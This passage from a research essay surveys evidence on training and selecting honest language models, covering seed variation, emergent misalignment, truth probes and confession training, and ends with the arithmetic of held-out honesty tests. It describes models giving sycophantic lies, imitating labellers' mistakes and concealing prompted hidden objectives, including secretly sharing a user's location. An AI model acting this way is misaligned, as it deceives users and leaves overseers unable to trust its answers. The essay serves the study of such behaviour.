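D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples of the familiar kind. These models can behave differently once they are in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test, but between 5 and 55 per cent on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails.

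The honest reporter and the labeller imitator are an extreme case of underspecification because they give identical answers to every training question. Training could produce either one, but in practice it might produce the same wrong rule every time, as with BERT and passives.

The BERT copies also seem to differ in kind, not just degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that generalised and the copies that used the shortcut lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings with low training error, separated from other basins by settings with higher error. If honesty works the same way, further training on the same questions is unlikely to move an imitator into the other basin, so starting again with a new seed would be better.

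*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in small models that learned addition. The researchers trained models with different random seeds and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed one high cluster and one low one. Such a split would make selection easier, because a developer could set the pass mark between the clusters.

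Some differences between runs are only noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of standard BERT on one task. The top 15 per cent of runs on one set of questions did only 0.09 per cent better than average on a second set of the same kind. The runs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the second set, but an estimated 0.21 points over all questions of that kind. Most of the difference therefore came from which questions happened to be in the test. For a larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the difference between its runs was real.

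The choice of questions doesn't explain the HANS results. HANS has about 1,000 pairs of each type, so that choice would typically move a score by a point or two, but the scores for swapped subjects and objects were up to 66 points apart.

### Three ways to choose a model

Researchers who train image classifiers faced the same choice around 2020. They wanted, for example, a model trained on photographs to recognise the same objects in cartoons. They call each source of data, such as photographs or cartoons, a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare methods for training models that work on a new domain, holding out one domain each time for the final test. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method, then chose among the resulting models using three different rules.

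The table shows what each rule would mean in the French case. It gives accuracies on the hidden target for models trained with the standard method.

| Choose the model that does best on | In the French case | Average over seven datasets | Colored MNIST dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | More questions about grammar and word meanings | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| A whole domain left out of training | Questions about tone, which bilingual speakers can answer | 63.8% | 34.2% |
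| The target domain itself | Questions that no available person can answer | 68.9% | 58.5% |

Testing candidates on familiar questions can't separate an honest reporter from an imitator, because both give the answers that the labellers approve. If the reference answers to the extra test questions contain the same mistakes as the training labels, the test can even favour the imitator.

Choosing a model by its performance on the target questions requires trusted answers to questions that nobody can check. If developers had those answers, they could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this selection rule an oracle and don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods. They included it to see how much better the choice of model could have been.

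The remaining option is to choose a model by its performance on a domain held out of training. This assumes that the held-out domain and the target domain are both typical of some wider family, so that success on one suggests success on the other. For honesty, it means assuming that a model that reports its beliefs about tone will also report its beliefs about subjects beyond human knowledge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that such assumptions cannot be tested in advance.

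The left-out domain was a worse guide than familiar data. Most of the difference came from one dataset, Colored MNIST, and without it the three averages are 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 per cent. The dataset contains handwritten digits in two classes. A digit's colour helps to predict its class, but the relationship changes between domains, so a model that relies on colour can do badly in a new one. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so hiding one as the target and leaving out another for validation leaves one for training. A model can't learn from a single domain that colour is unreliable, which probably explains part of the low score. Developers who hold back whole kinds of question to test honesty may face a similar trade-off, since the model then trains on less variety.

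Another method in the comparison was designed to ignore shortcuts that change between domains. On Colored MNIST it scored 51.8 per cent when the researchers chose its settings using familiar data, 36.3 per cent when they used a left-out domain, and 70.2 per cent when they used the target domain. The 20 settings they tried included some that gave a much better model, but they could identify those only by using the target's answers. Similarly, a developer might have an honest reporter among the candidates but choose a different model because the held-out questions were too unlike the ones that mattered.

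Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used the left-out domain to choose the settings, and then trained a new model with those settings on all the available domains. Nobody had tested that final model on an unfamiliar domain, which would be risky here. If the seed matters as much as it did for BERT, settings that produced an honest reporter once might produce an imitator the next time. Developers should therefore deploy the same model that passed the test.

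### Differences between runs of current models

Large models are expensive to fine-tune, so researchers seldom repeat a run with several seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) calls comparisons across seeds rare. The habit is also old. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites an analysis of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

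Much of the recent evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. In the standard example, some models trained on code with hidden security flaws give violent or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. Honesty is only one part of the behaviour that changes.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Two of the 12 were significantly more misaligned after insecure code on both seeds, and three on only one seed. Six showed no such effect, and one had complete results for only one seed.

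These categories exaggerate the role of chance. Llama-3.1-70B counts as misaligned on only one seed, but its alignment score fell on both, by 0.99 points on the first (narrowly missing statistical significance) and 2.06 on the second. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as misaligned on both seeds, yet its drops of 3.06 and 4.42 points were further apart.

The same study used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its scores measure the truth of answers rather than honesty. Nine models became significantly less truthful than their secure-code counterparts on at least one seed, four of them on both. Only five of the 15 affected cases showed declines in both truthfulness and alignment, so a developer who tested only for general misbehaviour would have missed most of the losses in truthfulness.

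Two seeds are too few to show how wide the variation is. *ufakzeka-1*, a 2026 paper about a Turkish chat model with only 151 million parameters, reports that three copies trained on identical data failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials about the model's identity. The developers concluded that two seeds can't distinguish a better recipe from luck at this scale, and began training three each time. Larger models may vary less, but two runs would not be enough to establish that either.

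*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base model, so choosing the best run would have limited the increase but not prevented it.

Some apparent differences between runs may also be noise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice while varying how the training step size changed over time. They found no run that learned the task at least as well as another and was also clearly better aligned, and the small advantages they saw shrank as they added test questions. They tested only one model, one dataset and one kind of variation, so other changes might have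 produced a clearly better-aligned run. Still, the result suggests that developers should retest a promising candidate on new questions before concluding that it differs from the others.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) comes closest to measuring how honesty varies by seed. It studies when reinforcement learning (training by reward) with automatically checked answers teaches a model to bluff. At one reward setting, two runs that differed only in seed scored 76 and 35 for honesty. At a slightly different setting, with longer training, four seeds scored between 68 and 85. At several other settings, every run scored zero. The runs are few, but they suggest that the seed matters most near the boundary between rewards that produce honesty and rewards that don't. Far from that boundary, developers would do better to change the reward than to train more candidates.

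No published study seems to have directly measured how much trained candidates differ in honesty on hard questions. McCoy and colleagues made this kind of comparison for grammar. A similar study of honesty would train many copies of a current model on checkable questions, then compare how honestly they answer harder ones. Until someone does this, developers can't assume that a new seed will produce a candidate that differs in honesty.

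### Changing more than the seed

Changes to the training data can have much larger effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong advice in several fields, with three seeds for each. Misalignment spread in the models trained on wrong advice but not in those trained on correct advice. The subject of the advice may matter less. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8 per cent of cases after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent for financial advice and 27.3 per cent for sports advice.

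Seemingly trivial differences in training data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained models into misalignment and back out of it. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the answers in the training data. If one candidate's training answers are longer than another's, a difference in the candidates' behaviour may have little to do with what those answers say.

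Candidates with the same base model can also misbehave for different internal reasons. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared two copies of one model, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. The medical copy became less misaligned when researchers removed the pattern of activations associated with its own misalignment, but more misaligned when they instead removed the pattern found in the insecure-code copy. A probe that detects dishonesty in one candidate might likewise fail on another.

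Whether a model's honesty carries over to unfamiliar questions can depend on how it was trained. *Spilling the Beans* compared two ways of teaching a model to admit false answers. In one, the model learned to give the false answers itself and then admit them, while in the other, the researchers supplied the false answers and trained only the admissions. When the researchers then questioned the models about hidden objectives, the models trained only on admissions did not reveal theirs in any of the tasks.

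Developers can easily vary the stopping point, because they can save copies of a model throughout a single run. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment usually appeared late. On either seed, a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 saved at step 8 of about 40 had learned at least 93 per cent of the insecure-code task without becoming significantly misaligned. But whether a good stopping point exists can depend on the seed. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole task by step 20 and was still as truthful as its secure-code counterpart. With the other, keeping it truthful required stopping at about step 3, when it had learned only 6 per cent of the task.

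Copies of a model from early and late in training can also differ in why they are honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two stages in the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 family. The researchers trained copies to believe either that their grader rewarded honesty or that it rewarded finishing the task. The early copies broke promises and fabricated reports at similar rates under either belief. The belief made a much larger difference in the late copies. A late copy might therefore pass an honesty test only because it believes the test rewards honesty.

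Changing the base model may produce the most varied candidates. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traces biases in models' judgements mainly to pretraining, though fine-tuning modifies them. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds. However, base models also differ in knowledge, so a candidate's low score on tone may reflect weak French rather than dishonesty.

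## Experiments on whether truthful answering carries over to harder questions

In 2021, Christiano gave the French experiment about a 50 per cent chance of success, while the sceptic gave it a more than 80 per cent chance of failure. Their forecasts depended partly on what each would count as success. The sceptic thought honesty might carry over somewhat better in translation than elsewhere, but probably not completely. Christiano's standard was also demanding. For developers to keep using a method however capable models became, its answers would have to reflect all of the model's knowledge.

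Another commenter asked Christiano to judge a hypothetical result. A model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, while a model trained only to sound coherent about tone gives them 17 per cent of the time. Christiano said he would tentatively call this a negative result. He also guessed that training on grammar and word meanings alone would not work, but that the chances would be much better if labellers also penalised plainly irrelevant answers about tone.

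Researchers have since run many related experiments, but they don't all measure the same thing:

- Some measure accuracy, the share of answers that are correct.
- Some measure honesty, for which the researchers need separate evidence of what the model believes.
- Others train a probe and measure how well it separates true statements from false ones, whatever the model itself would say.

Only the honesty studies measure directly whether a model reports its beliefs.

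### Easy training questions and hard test questions

The early results on accuracy were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, worked mainly with Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. They sorted exam questions by how hard people find them, using measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Then they taught the model with easy questions, either by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or by training on 160, and tested it on hard ones. Their main measure was

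share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

The experiments measured a model's accuracy on hard questions with no examples, after learning from easy questions, and after learning from hard ones. They then calculated how much of the gain from hard examples the model also got from easy ones. For example, using invented figures, if accuracy is 50 per cent with no examples, 60 per cent after hard examples and 58 per cent after easy ones, easy examples recover 80 per cent of the gain. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70 and 100 per cent on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions.

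The share of the gain recovered fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level science questions, examples from the eighth grade of American schools recovered 74 per cent of the gain, and examples from the third grade, written for eight-year-olds, still recovered 57 per cent. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They also tried trivially simple examples in the same format, and accuracy still depended on how hard the examples were, so the model was probably learning more than the format.

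Training on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard college-level questions than training on hard examples when 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong. This supports keeping the training questions well within the labellers' ability. However, the experiment varied only how many labels were wrong. Predictable mistakes could do more harm, because they favour a model that imitates the labellers over one that answers truthfully.

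Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran a similar experiment with competition mathematics problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They trained Llemma models on solutions to levels 1 to 3 and compared them with models trained on solutions to all five levels. They used two collections of solutions, one written by an early version of GPT-4 and the other by ChatGPT. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 test problems, with one attempt at each.

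| Model size | Solutions written by | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | GPT-4 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | ChatGPT | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion parameters | GPT-4 | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34 billion parameters | ChatGPT | 35.4% | 32.2% |

The differences are small, but the test problems cover all five levels. Slightly under half of the problems in the collection are at levels 1 to 3, so a loss confined to levels 4 and 5 would look only about half as large in these figures. The largest difference, 3.2 points, could be a loss of about 6 points on those harder levels.

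Sun and colleagues got better results from models that grade solutions than from models that write them. They had expected graders to generalise better, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. They trained a grader on easy problems only, then used it to assess 1,024 attempts at each test problem, and the larger Llemma reached 52.5 per cent. When they used such a grader to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the smaller Llemma reached 34.0 per cent. These scores are low by current standards, but the advantage of graders over writers may still hold.

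A later study was much less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how hard language models find them, using published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. The researchers split each set into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Most of the gains were on groups of similar difficulty. They shrank as the gap grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model.

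Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to the 2024 results, but both could be right, for several reasons.

People and models find different questions hard. Kordi and colleagues compared human measures of difficulty with their own measure of difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics set, and many correlations were close to zero or negative. A set of questions that are hard for people therefore contains many that are easy for a model.

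Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent untrained, and 51 per cent after training on either easy or hard questions. The first comparison would show that easy questions work as well as hard ones, but the second would show a gain of only one percentage point.

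**Training method.** *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen models on 802 small problems and tested them on larger ones of the same kind. Every training method improved results on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. They also set every random seed to 42, so their experiment doesn't show how much results might vary between runs.

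For choosing an honest model, the most important measure of difficulty is how hard a question is for people, because that determines whether the labellers can check the answer. The 2024 experiments are therefore more relevant than they might seem after the 2025 critique. But all of these studies measured accuracy, using answer keys meant to be correct at every level of difficulty. They include no questions on which the labellers are known to share a mistake, so a model that reports honestly and one that imitates competent labellers would score about the same.

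### When the common answer is wrong

Questions with a tempting wrong answer are a better test of whether truthful answering carries over. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models, which here read an instruction and two responses and pick the one that better follows the instruction. The researchers built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In some pairs, the test set differed greatly from the training set, such as university mathematics after arithmetic or Spanish after English. In others, the test questions checked for a particular failure, such as flattering the user or repeating a popular mistake.

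A reward model could do badly on Spanish because it was never taught to judge Spanish responses, or because it doesn't know Spanish. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached after training on the test subject itself:

elicitation = accuracy after training elsewhere / accuracy after training on the test subject.

This is much like Christiano's proposal to compare two models on the same column of his grid. The researchers limited the extra training to at most 650 examples so that it would mostly draw out existing knowledge rather than add more.

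After standard fine-tuning, LLaMA-30B, the largest model tested, averaged 85 per cent elicitation across the large changes of subject. For example, after learning to judge answers to programming instructions, it got 84 per cent right on American history. On the tests for particular failures, average elicitation was 53 per cent, about what guessing between two responses would give.

In one of these tests, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that the answerer would receive $100 for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave a higher score to the response that used capital letters. Models trained on simple requests, such as one for a healthy grocery list, also did poorly on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions.

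Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models usually preferred whichever response was more predictable as ordinary text. This worked well for history and programming, where the predictable response is usually right, and badly for misconceptions, where many people have written the wrong answer. The good results on large changes of subject were therefore partly misleading. Larger models did better on these changes of subject but no better on the tests for particular failures.

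This suggests a third kind of candidate besides the honest reporter and the labeller imitator, which is a model that gives the answer people commonly write. It can do well on ordinary training questions but badly on questions about common misconceptions, even if its own labellers don't share them. To catch such a model, developers need some held-out questions on which common opinion is wrong, as well as questions on which their own labellers are wrong.

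GENIES also bears on Christiano's worry that the training text makes honesty about French too easy to learn. There, the training text made honesty harder to learn, because so many people repeat misconceptions in it. A model that relies on that text might look honest about French but fail on misconceptions and on questions that nobody has written about.

Reward models score answers, so the results might not hold for models that write their own. Like the studies of easy and hard questions, GENIES mainly measures accuracy, although dividing that accuracy by what the model can do removes much of the effect of ignorance. Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that work on the model's internal activations. These did better than standard fine-tuning on average, but on 6 of the 15 hardest tests they still did about as well as guessing or worse.

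### Reading the answer from inside the model

A probe might recover correct answers from a model even when the model's own answers can't be trusted. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had deliberately trained to answer wrongly. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob.

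For example, one set asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. Bob says yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, so he places Sydney in the north and New York in the south. In the addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. These rules make Bob's errors predictable, and a model that answers as Bob would is a kind of labeller imitator.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. They used the score called performance gap recovered:

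(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best method had an AUROC of 0.79 on average. A probe that had learned Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and one that had learned Alice's set the ceiling at 0.87, so the method recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. It recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those in training.

Results varied widely around this average. The best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap on the hemisphere questions and 40 per cent on a set of science questions. Probes in the network's middle layers mostly matched the true answers, whereas probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of question used for training. Developers could apply this rule without having any answers to the harder questions.

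The experiment shows that a model can give a false answer while its activations still contain the true one. This is encouraging for probes, but not for relying on the models' own answers, which were wrong by design. The models had also learned to answer correctly for Alice, which made it useful for them to keep track of the truth. A model trained only on Bob's labels might not represent the correct answer so clearly.

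Two studies from 2026 examined how far such probes carry over. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so the poor results on sycophantic lies were not due to a general failure to carry over.

To collect those lies, the researchers asked the model science questions without context, then asked again with a made-up user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths did almost as badly in another test, where the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on that test scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below guessing, because it had largely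 learned to detect what the user expected.

But a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some general representation of truth alongside several narrower ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. This helps to explain why some earlier studies found that truth probes carry over and others found that they don't. A probe's failure to carry over does not prove that the model lacks a general representation.

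The researchers could predict almost exactly which probes would carry over. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test data, the similarity of the probes is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

The correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test statements accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe did on new data. But one of the two probes must be trained on the new kind of data, which requires correct labels, so developers can't calculate this correlation for questions that nobody can answer.

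Training models to be helpful in conversation may make their sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore include examples of sycophancy in the probe's training data, though comparing answers with and without a user's opinion would again miss a model that always gives the answer labellers prefer.

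The other study varied difficulty instead of the kind of truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built questions that use the same simple knowledge but need more steps. Their examples include statements like these:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Two facts | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
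| Counting | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the two-fact statements scored 0.57 on the counting statements. A probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained much of the information needed to classify them. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also did much worse on sums with two or three steps.

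Probes did fairly well on harder questions in the quirky models, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because "harder" means different things in the two studies. For Mallen and colleagues, a harder question was the same kind of question but might involve a smaller city or a larger number, while for Poulis and colleagues it needed extra steps. In the French case, the first kind of difficulty is like a rare word, and the second is like irony, where the reader has to combine the literal meaning with the situation. Developers who test a probe on rare words should not assume that it will work on irony.

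Probes trained on arithmetic carried over better to simple facts when the researchers asked the model whether a statement was correct than when they just presented the statement. With the question, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts. Early in the network, probes trained on plain statements got negated ones almost perfectly backwards, because they had learned something closer to the wording than to the truth.

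Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not study what the models answered. A model that can count cities correctly when it writes out its reasoning might still have activations that a simple probe can't read. Mallen and colleagues' models, in contrast, gave false answers even though their activations were readable. A high or low probe score is therefore weak evidence about a model's honesty unless researchers also compare the probe with the model's answers.

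### Teaching models to admit false answers

*Spilling the Beans* measures honesty more directly. The researchers wrote a hidden objective into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, told the model to keep it secret, and later asked whether it had one. Because the objective was in the prompt, the model could hardly deny it out of ignorance. In one task, the model booked travel for conference visitors under a secret instruction to use only American Airlines, even though that was far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

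The training was much simpler than these tasks. It used 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one, for a total of 770 examples. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives.

Before this training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it made false confessions in at most 1 per cent of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, the result held even when the model had an innocent cover story to offer.

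In two of the tasks, the copies that trained only on the admissions, and so revealed no details of their objectives, were also much worse at admitting that they had an objective. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, to make the false answers more like the model's own behaviour, partly restored the effect.

The researchers suggest that the model learns more when it is less honest to begin with, because training has more to correct. When they trained a copy only to give the false answers, its accuracy in admitting that they were false fell from 99 to 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. If the researchers are right, a developer who trains a model only on grammar questions, which it already answers honestly, may teach it very little about honesty. The same study also compared labels that matched the model's beliefs with labels that matched the facts, and found that labels have to match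 its beliefs.

Some confessions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. The hidden objective came with an instruction to keep it secret, and the model's tendency to follow its developer's instructions over a conflicting user request fell from 72 to 61 per cent. The researchers doubt that disobedience was the main cause of the effect. They also warn that an objective given in a prompt may differ from one that a model has acquired in training and can't put into words. The training also did not stop the model from pursuing its hidden objectives.

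Training examples may not need to be about honesty to encourage it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on several collections of honest answers and, as a control, on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and replies. Alpaca also produced high honesty scores, and the researchers suggest that normal chat training might encourage honesty too. The details of the examples clearly mattered in *Spilling the Beans*, but anyone who reports that honesty training works should also show what the same amount of ordinary training does.

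### How close the tests come to questions that nobody can answer

All of these studies used questions that somebody can answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that their models had seen the test questions before. The tests differ in who can answer the questions and whether a model that imitates its labellers would fail.

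| Study | What it measures | Who can answer the test questions | Would a labeller imitator fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, Kordi and colleagues | Accuracy | People with enough education | Not if the labellers it imitates have that education |
| Clymer and colleagues | Accuracy, adjusted for ability | People who have checked the facts | Only where its labellers share the misconception |
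| Mallen and colleagues | A probe's reading | Anyone who knows the facts | Yes, but the test is of the probe |
| Ying and colleagues | A probe's reading | Researchers who have the model's answer without a user's opinion | Only if that answer is honest |
| Poulis and colleagues | A probe's reading | Anyone who can look up cities or do sums | The study doesn't test answers |
| *Spilling the Beans* | Honesty | Anyone who can read the model's instructions | Unclear, because the model was hiding an objective and not copying a mistake |

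The studies of hard exam questions come closest to the real problem in one respect, because a labeller at one level might be unable to check answers at the next. But the exams were written by people who knew the answers, and much similar material is on the web. The quirky models come closest in another respect, because Bob's mistakes are predictable and the model has the information to answer correctly. But his mistakes follow simple rules that researchers chose, while real labellers' mistakes are more varied and more plausible. *Spilling the Beans* has the clearest evidence of what information the model has, but its questions are not hard, since the model only has to repeat what it has just read.

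Another difference is the size of the jump from training questions to test questions. Hase and colleagues, Kordi and colleagues, and Poulis and colleagues all found weaker results when the jump was larger. Questions beyond all labellers require a larger jump than any of these, though nobody knows how much larger, or whether the trend holds in the same way for larger models. Some of the worst results also came from tests in which a pleasing or popular answer competes with the true one, which is where an honest reporter and an imitator would differ most.

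For these reasons, the evidence doesn't settle the forecasts of 2021. An experiment that could settle them would combine parts of the existing ones. Researchers would train a current model on questions that ordinary labellers can check, then test it on harder questions where those labellers all make the same mistake. They would also need evidence that the model has learned the right answer, perhaps from a probe or from a copy trained on experts' answers. If the model still gave the labellers' answer, that would be strong evidence against relying on honesty to carry over. It would not be evidence against having people use AI systems to help them check answers they couldn't check alone, as the sceptical commenter pointed out in 2021 and Christiano agreed.

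## The arithmetic of rejecting a model and training another

Researchers have not yet measured how often training produces an honest reporter. Developers can still assume a rate and calculate how much a held-out test would help and how many models they would have to train. MacDermott did this in March 2025 for alignment in general (whether an AI has the aims its developers intended), and the same arithmetic works for honesty.

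### What a pass is worth

This example uses MacDermott's illustrative assumption that 10 per cent of candidates are good, which here means that they report honestly. If 90 per cent of honest candidates and 10 per cent of dishonest ones pass the test, then out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 honest ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 dishonest ones. So 180 candidates pass, and half of them are honest.

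In general, let h be the base rate, s the share of honest candidates that pass, and f the share of dishonest candidates that pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(honest | pass) = hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

= (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Fifty per cent may seem low for a test that is right nine times in ten. An honest candidate is nine times as likely to pass as a dishonest one, but there are nine times as many dishonest candidates, and the two cancel out. This is easier to see in odds:

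odds of honesty after a pass = odds before the test × s/f.

The odds start at 1 to 9, the test multiplies them by 9, and the result is 1 to 1.

When honest candidates are rare, passing a dishonest candidate is a more important error than failing an honest one. If developers improved the test so that 99 per cent of honest candidates passed instead of 90, a candidate that passed would have a 52 per cent chance of being honest, barely higher than before. If they instead cut the share of dishonest candidates that pass from 10 per cent to 1, the chance would rise to 91 per cent.

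Only 10 of the 820 candidates that fail are honest, so a developer who deploys a rejected model has about a 1 per cent chance of getting an honest one, much lower than with an untested model.

### How many models developers would have to train

The share of candidates that pass is hs + (1 − h)f, or 18 per cent in this example. Developers would therefore train an average of about 5.6 candidates (1/0.18) for each one they accept. About 14 per cent of developers would reject all of their first ten candidates.

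Many developers could not afford ten runs. If the budget allows only three, there is a 55 per cent chance that all three candidates fail. A developer who then deploys the last one anyway, perhaps because a product is due, lowers the 50 per cent chance to about 23 per cent overall. What to do when the money runs out is therefore part of the method, and is probably best decided before the first run.

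A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 9 again, provided that its mistakes are independent of those of the first.

| Tests that a candidate must pass | Chance that an accepted model is honest | Average number of candidates trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| One | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two | 90% | 11.1 |
| Three | 98.8% | 13.6 |

The third test adds few runs because most candidates that pass the first two are honest. If 10 per cent of training runs produce an honest model, finding one takes ten runs on average, even with a perfect test.

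Independence is a strong assumption. Two sets of tone questions graded by the same bilingual speakers will share those speakers' blind spots, and a candidate that passed one by luck or by some shortcut may well pass the other. Suppose that dishonest candidates that passed the first test have a 50 per cent chance of passing the second, rather than 10 per cent. The second test then multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.8, raising the chance of honesty from 50 to 64 per cent.

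Developers could also keep one test and raise the pass mark. If 60 per cent of honest candidates and 2 per cent of dishonest ones reached the higher mark, an accepted model would have a 77 per cent chance of being honest, and finding one would take about 13 training runs. Two independent tests at the old mark give a higher chance of honesty with fewer runs, so adding a different kind of question may help more than making the same test stricter.

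The cost of a run depends on what the developers change. A new seed requires only another round of fine-tuning, but a new base model can cost far more.

MacDermott also considered how the method performs in bad conditions. If only 1 per cent of candidates are honest, and they are only twice as likely to pass as dishonest ones, passing raises the odds of honesty from 1:99 to 2:99, or a chance of about 2 per cent. MacDermott suggested that several fairly good independent tests might together be as good as one excellent test. They can raise the odds as much, but developers may have to train many more candidates. If each test passes 80 per cent of honest candidates and 40 per cent of dishonest ones, it takes seven independent tests to bring the chance of honesty above one half, and only about a fifth of honest candidates pass all seven. Developers would train about 270 candidates for each one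 they accepted. If honesty is that rare, they need better training methods more than better tests.

### Why a training penalty can waste the same test

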